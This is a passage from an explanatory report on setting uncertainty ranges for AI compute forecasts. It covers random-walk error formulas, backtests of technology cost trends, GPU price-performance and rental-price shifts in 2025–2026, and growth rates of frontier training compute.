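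The random walk is one of two natural models of steady exponential growth. The other is a trend-stationary series, which has a fixed trend line and deviations that each last only one year. A year of unusually heavy spending, for example, would not affect later years.

Forecast errors then grow much more slowly, because past shocks do not accumulate. The variance is the squared scatter around the line multiplied by

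1 + 1/n + d²/S

Here n is the number of observations, d is the distance in years from the middle of the data to the forecast date, and S is the sum of squared distances of the observation dates from that middle. With 15 yearly values, S is 280, and d is 11 for a forecast four years ahead. The table applies both models to the illustrative series, using the normal multiplier for 90% coverage.

| Horizon | Factor either way, fixed trend line | Factor either way, random walk with drift |
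|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 years | 2.9 | 8.6 |
| 10 years | 3.5 | 50 |

The models give similar forecasts for next year but very different ones for the next decade, so a forecaster cannot choose between them by checking short-term forecasts. A formal test is little help with so few data. Lee and Scholtes applied the Dickey–Fuller test, which checks for a random walk, to simulated series that revert to their mean. Even with 120 observations, the test failed to rule out a random walk in about 70% of cases.

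Comparing changes over different spans gives a rough indication of whether the series follows a random walk or returns to its trend line. Four-year changes should vary more than one-year changes in a random walk, but not in a series that returns to its line, where both contain only the temporary deviations at their two ends. In the illustrative series, the standard deviation is 0.25 OOM for one-year changes and 0.39 OOM for four-year changes, which favours the random walk.

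Many real inputs probably combine changes that carry over to later years with one-off noise. For example, the compute of a record-setting model reflects both the spending and hardware of its time and the peculiarities of that project. The one-off noise inflates K, and the random-walk formula then wrongly multiplies that excess by the horizon. Averaging several models in each year reduces this problem.

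### How the formula performed on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the random walk on historical costs, mostly of chemicals but also of computer hardware, energy, consumer goods, food and DNA sequencing. Of 66 technologies, they kept the 53 with a statistically significant improvement. At every possible date, they estimated the drift and K from the previous five changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated K so that they could pool technologies with very different volatility.

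Errors grew with the horizon at close to the rate the formula predicts, but average squared errors were about twice what independent shocks would produce. The likely reason is autocorrelation, the tendency of fast years to follow fast years.

Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. They chose θ = 0.63 to fit the forecast errors, and with that value the model matched both the size of the errors across horizons and their distribution. Direct estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25, which they rejected as too low to explain the errors. The higher value may compensate for other faults in the model, such as drifts that differ between periods.

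Errors fell as the estimation window grew from 4 changes to 16, roughly as they should if drift and volatility are constant. Some of the series contain structural breaks, and the pooled errors include their effects.

The test is of limited use for forecasting compute because it covers unit costs, whereas spending and training compute depend on investors' decisions and may behave differently. It also includes only technologies selected by their improvement over the whole period, which a forecaster at the time could not have known. That filter removes cases where progress stalled permanently and probably makes trends look more dependable. Even with this filter, there was some evidence that costs fell more slowly than forecast beyond about 11 years.

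Technologies that improved faster were also more volatile, and a straight line explained 87% of the variation in K between technologies. In natural logarithms, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For a technology that improves 1.4x a year, this gives a K of about 0.12 OOM. A forecaster with only three or four yearly values could use this relationship to check an estimate of K. It should not be used for growth of 5x a year, which is faster than anything in the sample.

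### Measure variation over spans as long as the forecast

Multiplying a one-year standard deviation by the square root of the horizon is correct only if yearly shocks are independent. Positive autocorrelation makes long-run variation larger. For the illustrative four-year forecast, Farmer and Lafond's full formula widens the range from a factor of 8.6 either way to a factor of 12 if θ is 0.25, or 16 if θ is 0.63. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) gives a shortcut for long horizons and large samples, which multiplies the error variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), or 1.9 when θ is 0.63. Four years is too short for the shortcut to be accurate. At the same θ, it gives a factor of 19 instead of the full formula's 16.

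Fifteen values are too few to estimate θ reliably. It is safer to measure variation directly over spans as long as the forecast, using four-year changes for a four-year forecast and one-year changes only for next year. These changes already reflect any autocorrelation or return to trend in the series. One method in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* (Kaack, Apt and colleagues, 2017) applies this rule by basing the range H years ahead on the standard deviation of all past changes between values H years apart.

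A forecaster who measures errors only at a short horizon and applies square-root scaling can set the long-horizon range far too narrow. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) derives ranges for economic growth from past errors separately at each horizon. Its 80% range is ±0.34 percentage points for growth in the current year and ±2.01 for the next. The second horizon is 4.5 times as long, so square-root scaling would have widened the range about twofold instead of nearly sixfold. Part of the reason is that a current-year forecast can draw on data for months that have already passed.

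When a series is short, variation measured over long spans needs a correction. The forecaster estimates the trend from the same data, so the trend partly follows the changes it is compared with. For a random walk whose yearly changes have variance K², with a trend fitted to m of those changes, the variance of past τ-year changes around the trend averages K²(τ − τ²/m). The variance of a τ-year forecast error is K²(τ + τ²/m). Error in the trend estimate therefore lowers the measured past variation and adds to the uncertainty of the forecast.

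Multiplying the measured standard deviation by the square root of (m + τ)/(m − τ) corrects for both effects. With 14 changes and a four-year horizon, the multiplier is the square root of 18/10, or 1.34. This raises the rolling-window figure from 0.39 to 0.52 OOM and widens the 90% range from a factor of 4.4 either way to about 7.2. That is close to the 8.6 from the formula, which is reassuring because the two calculations use the series differently.

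Neighbouring four-year spans share three of their four years, so the 11 spans hold far less information than 11 separate measurements. Only three spans fit into 14 years without overlapping. Using all 11 is still better than using three, but the forecaster should not calculate a margin of error as though they were independent. More frequent data do not solve this, because fifteen years of quarterly figures contain about four times as many observations but still only three non-overlapping four-year spans.

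Farmer and Lafond used simulation to account for overlapping forecasts. They generated many artificial datasets with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real one, ran the same forecasts on each, and checked whether the real errors looked typical of the simulated ones. A forecaster can do this for a single series in a spreadsheet.

Correlated errors do little harm when the record is long enough. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) examines day-ahead forecasts of electricity load, whose errors are strongly persistent. Its 90% ranges, based on past errors, covered close to 90% of outcomes over more than twelve years. Compute forecasters have no comparable record. When the horizon exceeds about a third of the series' length, a reasonable compromise is to take K from yearly changes, apply the random-walk formula, and show the result with and without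 autocorrelation.

### Ranges from experience curves

A forecaster can fit an experience curve instead of a trend in time. In an experience curve, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The range might be narrower if production explains part of the past variation in cost.

Lafond and colleagues tested this on 51 technologies, nearly the same set that Farmer and Lafond used. They derived a matching formula for the error variance:

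σ² × (τ + (total future growth in experience)² / (sum of squared yearly growth rates in the past))

Experience here means the logarithm of cumulative production, and σ is the standard deviation of the yearly cost changes that the curve does not explain. If experience always grows at the same rate, the expression in brackets reduces to τ + τ²/m, the same as for a time trend.

The two methods performed almost equally, though experience curves did slightly better at the longest horizons. Cumulative production rises almost as steadily as time, because a running total smooths out good and bad years. For solar modules, the unexplained yearly variation was 0.145 in natural logarithms with the experience curve and 0.153 with the time trend. The test also favored the experience curve by using actual future production figures, which real forecasters don't have.

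The formula gives a wider range in a boom, because an error in the estimated curve matters more when production moves far beyond the range of the data. If experience grows twice as fast over the next four years as it did over the past 14, the second term quadruples, and with σ = 0.25 OOM the 90% range widens from a factor of 8.6 either way to a factor of 16.

### Coverage levels and small samples

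The coverage level is a convention, but it changes the swing considerably. In the illustrative example, the factor either way is 5.3 at 80% coverage, 8.6 at 90% and 13 at 95%, so every input should have the same level. An 80% or 90% level is usually more practical, since estimates of the far tails from a short series are mostly guesswork.

A smaller sample widens the range because it increases both the τ²/m term and the Student's t multiplier. If K stays at 0.25 OOM, reducing the number of past changes from 14 to five widens the 90% range for four years ahead from a factor of 10 either way to a factor of 27. Five changes alone don't support a narrower range, but adding data from similar technologies may narrow it.

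A forecaster who works from past errors can also manage with less data. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) pools overestimates and underestimates by taking absolute errors, then sets the range as the forecast plus or minus one quantile of those errors. The method also prevents the range from narrowing as the horizon lengthens. Where chance variation in the raw errors would narrow it, the method averages the widths at the neighbouring horizons.

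Assuming a normal distribution often works better than using the observed distribution of a few past errors. Kaack and colleagues compared four ways of setting ranges for the US Energy Information Administration's yearly forecasts of 18 quantities, such as oil prices and electricity sales. They initially set the ranges with data from 1985 to 2002 and scored them on forecasts published from 2003 to 2014. A normal distribution with the standard deviation of past errors scored best for nine quantities. The method based on past changes in the quantity itself over the same horizon was best for three and second best for eight, so it is a good substitute when no record of earlier forecasts exists.

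Kaack and colleagues also found that correcting for past bias usually made forecasts worse, because the bias did not persist for most of the quantities they studied. A sensitivity range should therefore normally stay centred on the forecast, even if earlier forecasts ran too high. For prices, they measured errors in logarithms.

### Backtesting the finished range

A backtest of a range counts how often past outcomes fell inside it. Epoch AI's backtest of model counts measured only the size of the misses. In the illustrative series, the random-walk formula with a five-change window and K = 0.25 gives 90% ranges of ±1.10 OOM, and five of the six past errors fall inside them. This check is generous because K is estimated from the full series, whereas a forecaster at each earlier date would have had to estimate it from five changes.

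Six results cannot establish that a range is right. Even if all six were independent and the true coverage were 90%, there would be a 47% chance of at least one miss. Backtests are better at exposing ranges that are badly wrong. *Projection of global daily CO2 emissions in 2026* (2026) simulated a 68% range for the year's total emissions, then repeated this for 2021 to 2025 using data up to September of each year. Actual emissions fell outside the range in all five years. If the coverage were correct and the years independent, the chance of that would be about 0.3%.

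They responded by extending both ends of the range by the largest past miss, 264 million tonnes. This is sensible when there are too few errors to calculate a new percentile, but the extended range no longer has a 68% probability, or any known probability, of containing the outcome.

### Historical ranges against scenarios and expert judgement

The US energy forecasts include high and low scenarios, which the agency produces as sensitivity studies by varying a few assumptions. Many compute forecasters do something similar. Kaack and colleagues found that, on average, the range between the highest and lowest scenarios contained only 14% of actual values. Ranges based on past errors scored significantly better for almost all quantities. The agency attaches no probability to its scenarios, so the 14% figure does not contradict its claims, but anyone who read the scenarios as the likely limits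 was badly misled.

Experts also tend to set narrow ranges. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that experts' technology forecasts are often seriously overconfident, with outcomes too frequently outside the stated range. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) gives the most direct comparison of experts with models. For six energy technologies, it compares forecasts made from various past years with the costs observed in 2019. The ranges from the models, which were time trends and experience curves, contained the observed costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' central forecasts were closer. For 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'.

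Yet costs in almost all the technologies fell further than either group had forecast, probably because policy and market forces had changed the energy sector. The researchers acknowledge in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the evidence comes from one period and from linked technologies. It may therefore amount to one surprise counted several times. But AI inputs are at least as closely linked, so a single change in the industry could push spending, chip supply and training compute outside their historical ranges together, even if each range had passed its own backtest.

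## Ranges for hardware prices and performance per dollar

The growth rate of performance per dollar depends heavily on what the forecaster counts. In a 2019 study that Epoch AI cites, Bergal found that performance per dollar for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic and every 1.8 years for one kind of 16-bit arithmetic. Over four years, the first rate gives 1.9x growth and the second gives 4.7x. Epoch AI suspects that the 1.8-year figure is unreliable because it comes from only nine data points, but a forecaster who used it without checking would have started from a much faster trend.

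### Definitions that change the growth rate

Purchase prices and rents for the same chip can move very differently. Epoch AI estimates that the purchase price of an H100 fell 13%, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The rent on a one-year contract fell 44% between the first half of 2023 and October 2025, according to the price history published with the *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. Rent also covers electricity, buildings and the provider's margin, and it responds quickly to a shortage or a glut.

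Adjusting for inflation makes a smaller difference. In Epoch AI's series for AI chips sold since 2023, performance per dollar grows 49% a year in constant 2025 dollars and 45% a year in nominal dollars. The adjusted rate is higher because the adjustment raises the prices of earlier purchases. Over four years, the two rates compound to 4.9x and 4.4x. The spending forecast has to use the same kind of dollars as the price-performance forecast, or multiplying them will count inflation twice or leave it out.

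The choice between the best chip on sale and the average chip sold matters more. Google's TPU v6e delivers 3.6 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar, about 2.6 times the average for all AI chips sold at the end of 2025. Part of that gap arises because Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's custom chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's much larger margin. The average suits a forecast for the whole industry, while the cost of Google's chips suits a forecast of Google's own training runs.

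Precision is the number of bits that a chip uses for each number. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses peak speed at 32 bits and notes that modern training usually runs at lower, faster precisions. Epoch AI's sales series multiplies peak operations per second by the number of bits, so a chip that performs twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score at either precision. A developer who moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training on such a chip could double its FLOP count without changing this measure. The forecaster therefore has to add any expected change in precision separately and count it only once.

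Peak speed also differs from useful work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6x. The utilisation term in a training forecast should account for such differences.

Finally, the price may cover the chip alone or also include its share of the server and network. Epoch AI's $26,000 is for the chip alone, while the $34,000 in the earlier example of a $3 billion cluster includes servers and networking. If this overhead stays at about 30%, it lowers performance per dollar but does not change its growth rate. The overhead did not stay constant in early 2026, when memory prices soared and server makers raised their prices by much more than their component costs rose, as SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes. A series of chip prices does not include such an increase.

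### The record from 2006 to 2021

In the largest historical study, from 2022, Epoch AI merged two datasets to get 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their 32-bit speed per dollar. Performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72 years), which is equivalent to growth of 1.33x a year (1.29x to 1.36x).

This interval is narrow mainly because the dataset is large, but many of its 470 GPUs never trained an important AI model. Epoch AI also fitted the trend to the 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers commonly used. Their performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years, with an interval of 1.54 to 3.13 years. After four years, projections from the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of 2.5, compared with 1.24 for the full dataset. For the GPUs with the best performance per dollar in each month,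 the doubling time was 2.95 years.

Epoch AI preferred the figure for all 470 GPUs because it suspected that AI researchers had moved to better chips over time, which would make the trend for the GPUs they used steeper than the underlying progress in hardware. That is a good reason in a study of hardware, but a compute forecast should include the move to better chips because it affects how much compute developers get for their money.

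The study also describes doubling times below two years or above three years as implausible. Epoch AI's newer series has a doubling time of 1.7 years. The two results are compatible because the newer series covers a different period, leaves out gaming hardware and gives popular chips more weight. But a forecaster who set limits of two and three years in 2022 would have excluded the 2026 central estimate.

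### Sales-weighted growth since 2023

For its newer series, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides the total by the money spent on them. The series covers 24 chip types over the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025. A log-linear fit gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The bottom of that interval nearly equals the top of the interval from the 470 GPUs.

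Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year up to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year with the move to Nvidia's Blackwell chips (GB200 and GB300). The table shows that move, using Epoch AI's figures for each chip, weighted by spending. A value of 1 is the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price.

| Quarter | Average performance per dollar | Share of spending on GB200 and GB300 |
|---|---|---|
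| Q1 2023 | 0.92 | 0% |
| Q2 2024 | 0.98 | 0% |
| Q3 2024 | 1.03 | 0% |
| Q4 2024 | 1.29 | 20% |
| Q1 2025 | 1.60 | 47% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.96 | 60% |
| Q3 2025 | 2.27 | 72% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.32 | 79% |

Performance per dollar barely improved for individual chips in Epoch AI's data, because Epoch AI gives most chips a single price for their whole time on sale. Switching from an H100 to a GB300 multiplies performance per dollar by 2.3, but a buyer can do that only once. By the last quarter of 2025, when about four fifths of spending went to Blackwell, growth in performance per dollar had slowed to 2.5% in the quarter, or about 10% a year.

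Trade restrictions also affected the average. In early 2025, a tenth of spending went to the H20, a slow chip that Nvidia designed for China under US export controls. Without it, the first-quarter average would have been 1.75 instead of 1.60. H20 sales had stopped by the end of the year, which raised measured growth without any technical progress.

The estimated growth rate also depends on the method. Epoch AI's 49% comes from a line fitted to all 12 quarters. The first and last quarters alone, which determine the drift of a random walk, give 40% a year.

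### Three ranges for the next four years

A forecaster can take three obvious pairs of low and high values from the two studies. The earlier example used a $3 billion cluster that performs 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. For each pair, the last column of the table shows what the same money would buy four years later.

| Source of the range | Growth a year | Growth over four years | High value ÷ low value | Compute for the same money (FLOP) |
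|---|---|---|---|---|
| 470 GPUs, 95% interval | 1.29–1.36x | 2.8–3.4x | 1.24 | 8.3 × 10²⁶ to 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| Sales since 2023, 90% interval | 1.36–1.66x | 3.4–7.6x | 2.2 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ to 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Sales since 2023, slow and fast periods | 1.06–2x | 1.26–16x | 12.7 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ to 4.8 × 10²⁷ |

The ratio of 12.7 applies only if a slow or fast period could last four years, which is unlikely if the spurts follow chip generations. Suppose each generation brings 18 months of growth at 6% a year and then 18 months at 2x a year, as happened between 2023 and 2025. A full cycle takes three years and multiplies price-performance by 3.1. Any four-year period contains one full cycle and one extra year. Total growth is 3.3x if the extra year is slow and 6.2x if it is fast, a ratio of only 1.9.

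Shorter cycles could further reduce the effect of a period's starting date. The GB200 first appears in Epoch AI's sales data in the last quarter of 2024. Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, brought in nearly $20 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2026. With a regular two-year cycle, every four-year period would contain two full cycles, so its starting date would make no difference.

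A longer comparison also suggests that the spurts average out. Epoch AI calculates that the GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as Nvidia's P100 of 2016. That is growth of 49% a year over roughly nine years, the same as the fitted rate for 2023–2025. Two selected chips are weak evidence, but they are several generations apart, and growth of 6% or 100% a year would not fit the difference between them.

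The ratios of 1.24 and 2.2 are too narrow for forecasts because they come from confidence intervals, which leave out future shocks such as a delayed hardware generation or a jump in profit margins. Epoch AI calculated its recent interval by resampling quarters. If it treated them as independent, the interval is probably too narrow even for the trend, because fast quarters tend to follow other fast quarters.

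The random-walk formula from the previous section includes such shocks. Applied to the 11 quarterly changes in the sales series, it gives a 90% range with a ratio of about 7. The record from 2006 to 2021 gives a similar ratio. Farmer and Lafond's relationship between a technology's rate of improvement and its volatility predicts a yearly variation of about 0.10 OOM for a technology that improves 1.33x a year. With 15 years of data and a four-year horizon, the ratio is about 6.

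These calculations are rough. The sales series covers less than three years, shorter than the four-year forecast. The formula also ignores that the fast quarters came in a run, which makes the range too narrow, and that spurts tend to end once buyers have switched, which makes it too wide. Still, for what a dollar will buy in four years, a 90% range with a ratio of 6 or 7 is more reasonable than one with a ratio of 2.2.

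### The fall and rise of rental prices

Rental prices have varied more than purchase prices, and in 2025–2026 they changed direction. The H100 rented for about $4.70 an hour when it arrived in 2023, and Latent Space's *$2 H100s* reports that desperate start-ups soon paid more than $8. One-year contracts were cheaper, and their price fell for more than two years. The table averages the midpoints of SemiAnalysis' price ranges, which span the 25th to 75th percentiles of surveyed contracts.

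| Period | H100 rent per hour, one-year contract | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 | |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.98 | −2% |
| First half of 2024 | $2.58 | −13% |
| Second half of 2024 | $2.15 | −17% |
| First half of 2025 | $1.95 | −9% |
| July to October 2025 | $1.76 | −10% |
| April 2026 | $2.40 | +36% |

Most people in the market expected rents to keep falling. SemiAnalysis had described a buyers' market in which better technology would keep pushing rents down. Blackwell chips offered much cheaper computation, so observers expected the older H100 to lose its value as Blackwell chips became more common. Late in 2025, *Charts of the Week*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, still noted only that H100 rents seemed to have stabilised after falling over the spring and summer.

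The one-year rent fell to a low of $1.70 in October 2025, then rose 38% to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise partly to AI agents, open models, and image and video generation, which used far more computation than before. It also cites higher server prices, which led some operators to delay or abandon new clusters. On-demand capacity sold out, and customers had already booked everything due to come online until August or September.

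Different measures of the H100's price moved differently in the first quarter of 2026. SemiAnalysis' composite index, which combines many kinds of offer, stayed between $2.80 and $2.83, while SemiAnalysis' one-year contract price rose by about a third. In data from Ornn, which publishes prices for computing power, the H100 apparently fell to about 23% below its January level before recovering. A sensitivity range taken from one of these series may therefore not apply to another.

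News outlets have also reported conflicting figures from the Ornn data. Citing a comparison that Andreessen Horowitz published on 23 October 2026, Asianet Newsable reported that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. The Russian technology site iXBT reported increases of 54%, 111% and 143%, respectively, from the same data in *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026).

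A misreading probably explains part of the conflict. Andreessen Horowitz also compared rents with the level they would have reached if the chips had lost value evenly over six years, and found them 9% to 143% higher. iXBT's smallest and largest increases are also 9% and 143%, so it may have mistaken this gap for the rise since January. The H100 figures fit that explanation. Straight-line depreciation would have reduced the January rent by about 13% by late October, so a 35% rise would put rents about 55% above the depreciated level (1.35 / 0.87 = 1.55), close to iXBT's 54%. The H200 figures do not fit, since the same calculation gives a gap of about 200% instead of 143%. The 35% figure is safer to use for the H100, but a forecaster should check it against Ornn's own series before using it.

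Other sources agree on the direction up to the autumn, though not on the amount:

- Ornn's price for the B200, a Blackwell chip, went from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later, according to the venture investor Tunguz.
- Silicon Data, another price tracker, had the H100 rising from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in early August, and the B200 from just under $5 to $5.50–5.80, as *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) reports.
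- In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the median advertised rent at $3.53, which is 29% above the transaction price in its title.
- In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive told investors that customers renewing multi-year rentals of its Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, Observer reports. Nvidia benefits from the belief that its chips hold their value, and "up to" describes the most extreme renewals.

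By the end of the year, some rents were falling again. SemiAnalysis recorded a 10% drop in November in contract rents for the newer B300 and GB300 chips, according to Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out large clusters, replied that prices were falling only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs and were rising for large, well-connected ones. SpaceX cut its rates for smaller Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to $10–12, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Anthropic had also reportedly decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips, so SpaceX was looking for a new tenant and offered them at around $5 an hour, below Ornn's transaction price of $6.53.

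### What a range from the falling years would have missed

In October 2025, a forecaster could have used the six half-yearly averages up to that date to predict the H100 rent for April 2026. The rent fell by an average of 10% from one half-year to the next, so the central forecast is $1.52. The five changes have a standard deviation of about 0.06 in natural logarithms, which gives a 90% range of $1.33 to $1.75 after allowing for the small sample. The actual rent was $2.40, more than a third above the top of the range.

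A simpler range, from the smallest to the largest past change, would have done no better. Those changes were falls of 2% and 17%, so the range would have excluded any increase. Raising the coverage level to 95% would only have moved the upper limit to $1.82. The error came from the estimation window, which covered only a period when supply was catching up with demand.

On-demand rents had nearly doubled in 2023 during the first H100 shortage, so a forecaster who included that episode would have known that rents could rise steeply. Including it would have required some judgement, because the early figures come from a different kind of contract and one episode is not enough to estimate how often shortages occur. The tests for structural breaks in a later section would have helped only after rents had started rising again.

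The computation that a dollar of H100 rent could buy grew by about 26% a year from early 2023 to October 2025, then fell by 29% in the next six months, back to its mid-2024 level. A growth range of 1.06x to 2x a year, which looks very wide for purchase prices, does not include a year in which performance per dollar falls.

### When rents matter and when purchase prices do

Rents directly affect the cost of a training run if the developer rents the chips at current prices. The 88,000 H100s in the example cluster would use 211 million chip-hours in 100 days. The run would cost $359 million at $1.70 per chip-hour and $496 million at $2.35. If the budget stayed at $359 million, the higher rent would reduce training compute from 3.0 × 10²⁶ to 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

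Few of the largest runs use compute rented at the one-year price. AI companies usually reserve large clusters for four or five years, according to SemiAnalysis, and these contracts make up a very large share of the rental market. Such a company pays the rent it agreed when it signed, so a later increase affects it only when it renews or needs extra capacity. If a company has half its compute at an old price of $1.70 and has to renew the other half at $2.35, the same budget buys 14% less computation. If it rented everything at the new price, it would get 28% less. The forecaster should therefore vary the rent only for the share of compute that comes up for renewal before the run.

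A long commitment may also end early. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceX's computing capacity through 2029, but Sen reports that Musk has said SpaceX's agreements are relatively short and that either party can end them. Under contracts like these, current rents affect the buyer's costs sooner.

For a company that owns its cluster, purchase price is the right input. If rents rise after the purchase, the cluster still performs the same number of FLOP, but the owner gives up more rental income by using it for training. Higher rents may also lower the amortised cost of a run, since chips that keep their value for longer can be written off over more years. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, notes that Meta writes off most of its servers over 5.5 years. On that schedule, 100 days of a $3 billion cluster cost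 $149 million, compared with $205 million if it is written off over four years. A shortage can therefore raise the cost of a run for a company that rents chips and lower the reported cost for a company that owns them.

Owners still face the shortage when they buy more chips. According to TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA B200*, Silicon Data found in September 2026 that a B200 was worth 158% of its launch price about a year after it became widely available. SMM's *H100 Approaches 90,000, H200 Buyout Price Rises for Three Consecutive Days* recorded three price increases in a month for complete H200 servers in China. Large buyers who order directly from Nvidia may pay much less, but a developer who did pay 58% extra would lose a little over a year of progress in performance per dollar at 49% a year. Epoch AI's sales series would not show that loss because it ends in 2025 and keeps one price for nearly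 every chip. A forecaster who uses it for purchases from 2026 onwards therefore needs to check the starting price as well as the growth rate.

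## Ranges for training compute and spending

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. A forecaster can extrapolate that trend directly, or forecast spending and run duration separately and combine them with price-performance. Either way, the growth rate depends on which models the sample includes and when it starts. For spending, the rate also depends on which costs are counted.

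### Which models count as the frontier

In 2024, Epoch AI fitted growth rates to several overlapping groups of models, using data up to May of that year. It defined frontier models as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The last column of the table shows each central rate compounded over four years.

| Models | Data from | Growth a year (interval) | Growth over four years |
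|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 | 4.1x (3.7–4.6x) | 280x |
| Frontier models | 2010 | 5.3x (4.9–5.7x) | 790x |
| Frontier models, recent | 2018 | 4.2x (3.6–4.9x) | 310x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5x (7.4–12.2x) | 8,100x |
| Top language models | Mid-2020 | 5.0x (3.1–7.3x) | 625x |
| OpenAI's top models | August 2017 | 5.3x (2.5–10.2x) | 790x |
| Google DeepMind's top models | July 2012 | 4.9x (3.8–6.1x) | 580x |
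| Meta's top models | July 2015 | 7.1x (4.8–10.1x) | 2,500x |

Most of these are 90% intervals, but Epoch AI labels the ones for top language models and for Meta as 90% in one part of its article and 80% in another.

The 9.5x growth rate for notable language models should not set the top of a range for frontier training runs, because it reflects a one-time catch-up. Language models started far below the frontier and reached it around 2020, after which growth among the largest of them slowed to about 5x.

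Growth estimates also depend on the definition of "frontier". Epoch AI previously defined large-scale models as those whose compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for a two-year period, on a logarithmic scale. That definition gives growth of 3.7x a year, while the ten largest models in the same data give 5.3x. After four years, projections at these two rates differ by a factor of 4.2. Cottier and colleagues found a similar effect in costs. Selecting models by their distance above the compute trend excluded many early models and made cost growth look slower.

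The estimated growth rate depends little on how many models are included in the top group. Epoch AI tried every cutoff from the five largest models to the twenty largest, and the rate stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x.

### How the start date changes the growth rate

Growth in frontier training compute slowed between late 2016 and 2019, so a trend line fitted to data from 2010 onward combines a faster period with a slower one. One explanation, which Epoch AI offers without much confidence, is that early researchers were using far less compute than they could have, so they could scale up quickly until runs passed about 10²² FLOP and began to need large dedicated clusters.

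The growth rate after the slowdown depends heavily on whether the data include AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two models that play the board game Go and used most of their training compute to simulate games. Epoch AI's figure of 4.2x a year since 2018 excludes them. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards, which lowers the recent rate to 3.3x a year. Over four years, training compute would grow 310x at the higher rate and 120x at the lower one.

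A later start date avoids some of these problems but leaves less data. For notable models released since February 2022, Epoch AI found growth of 4.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. Compounded over four years, the ends of that interval differ by a factor of about 3,800, so the data cover too short a period to set a useful range. Estimates for top language models since 2020 have been more stable. The central estimate was 5.0x a year in 2024, 4.8x in a 2025 analysis and about 5x in 2026, while the interval narrowed from 3.1–7.3x to 4–6x. Each later estimate reuses the earlier data, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a stable growth rate than agreement between independent estimates would be.

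Epoch AI also tested how well growth rates from before GPT-3, OpenAI's May 2020 language model, would have predicted the training compute of later models. Its data up to June 2020 gave growth of 3.2x a year for notable models (90% interval 2.7–3.8x) and 6.9x for frontier models (5.9–8.0x). Extrapolating from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP to December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra, the notable-model interval gives 1.0 × 10²⁵ to 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the frontier interval gives 1.6 × 10²⁶ to 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, falls between the two ranges.

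Epoch AI considers the projection reasonably consistent with the outcome, which is true if a forecaster uses the full range from 3x to 7x. A forecaster who had chosen one group of models and used its confidence interval would have missed the outcome. This is only one outcome, and the comparison starts from a single model that may have been above or below the trend. But here the spread of rates across reasonable definitions was a better measure of the uncertainty than the confidence interval around either rate.

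For the largest language-model runs, 5x a year is a sensible central growth rate. The 4–6x interval is too narrow for a four-year range because it leaves out future shocks.

### What different cost measures show

According to Epoch AI, most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. Developers rarely publish what a training run cost, so researchers have to estimate it. Cottier and colleagues selected models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 that were among the ten largest at release. For each model, they found or estimated the price of the chips, then added the cost of the rest of the server and 23% for networking. They reduced this value to account for the hardware's age at the start of training. The run's cost was the value the hardware then lost over the chip-hours used, plus electricity.

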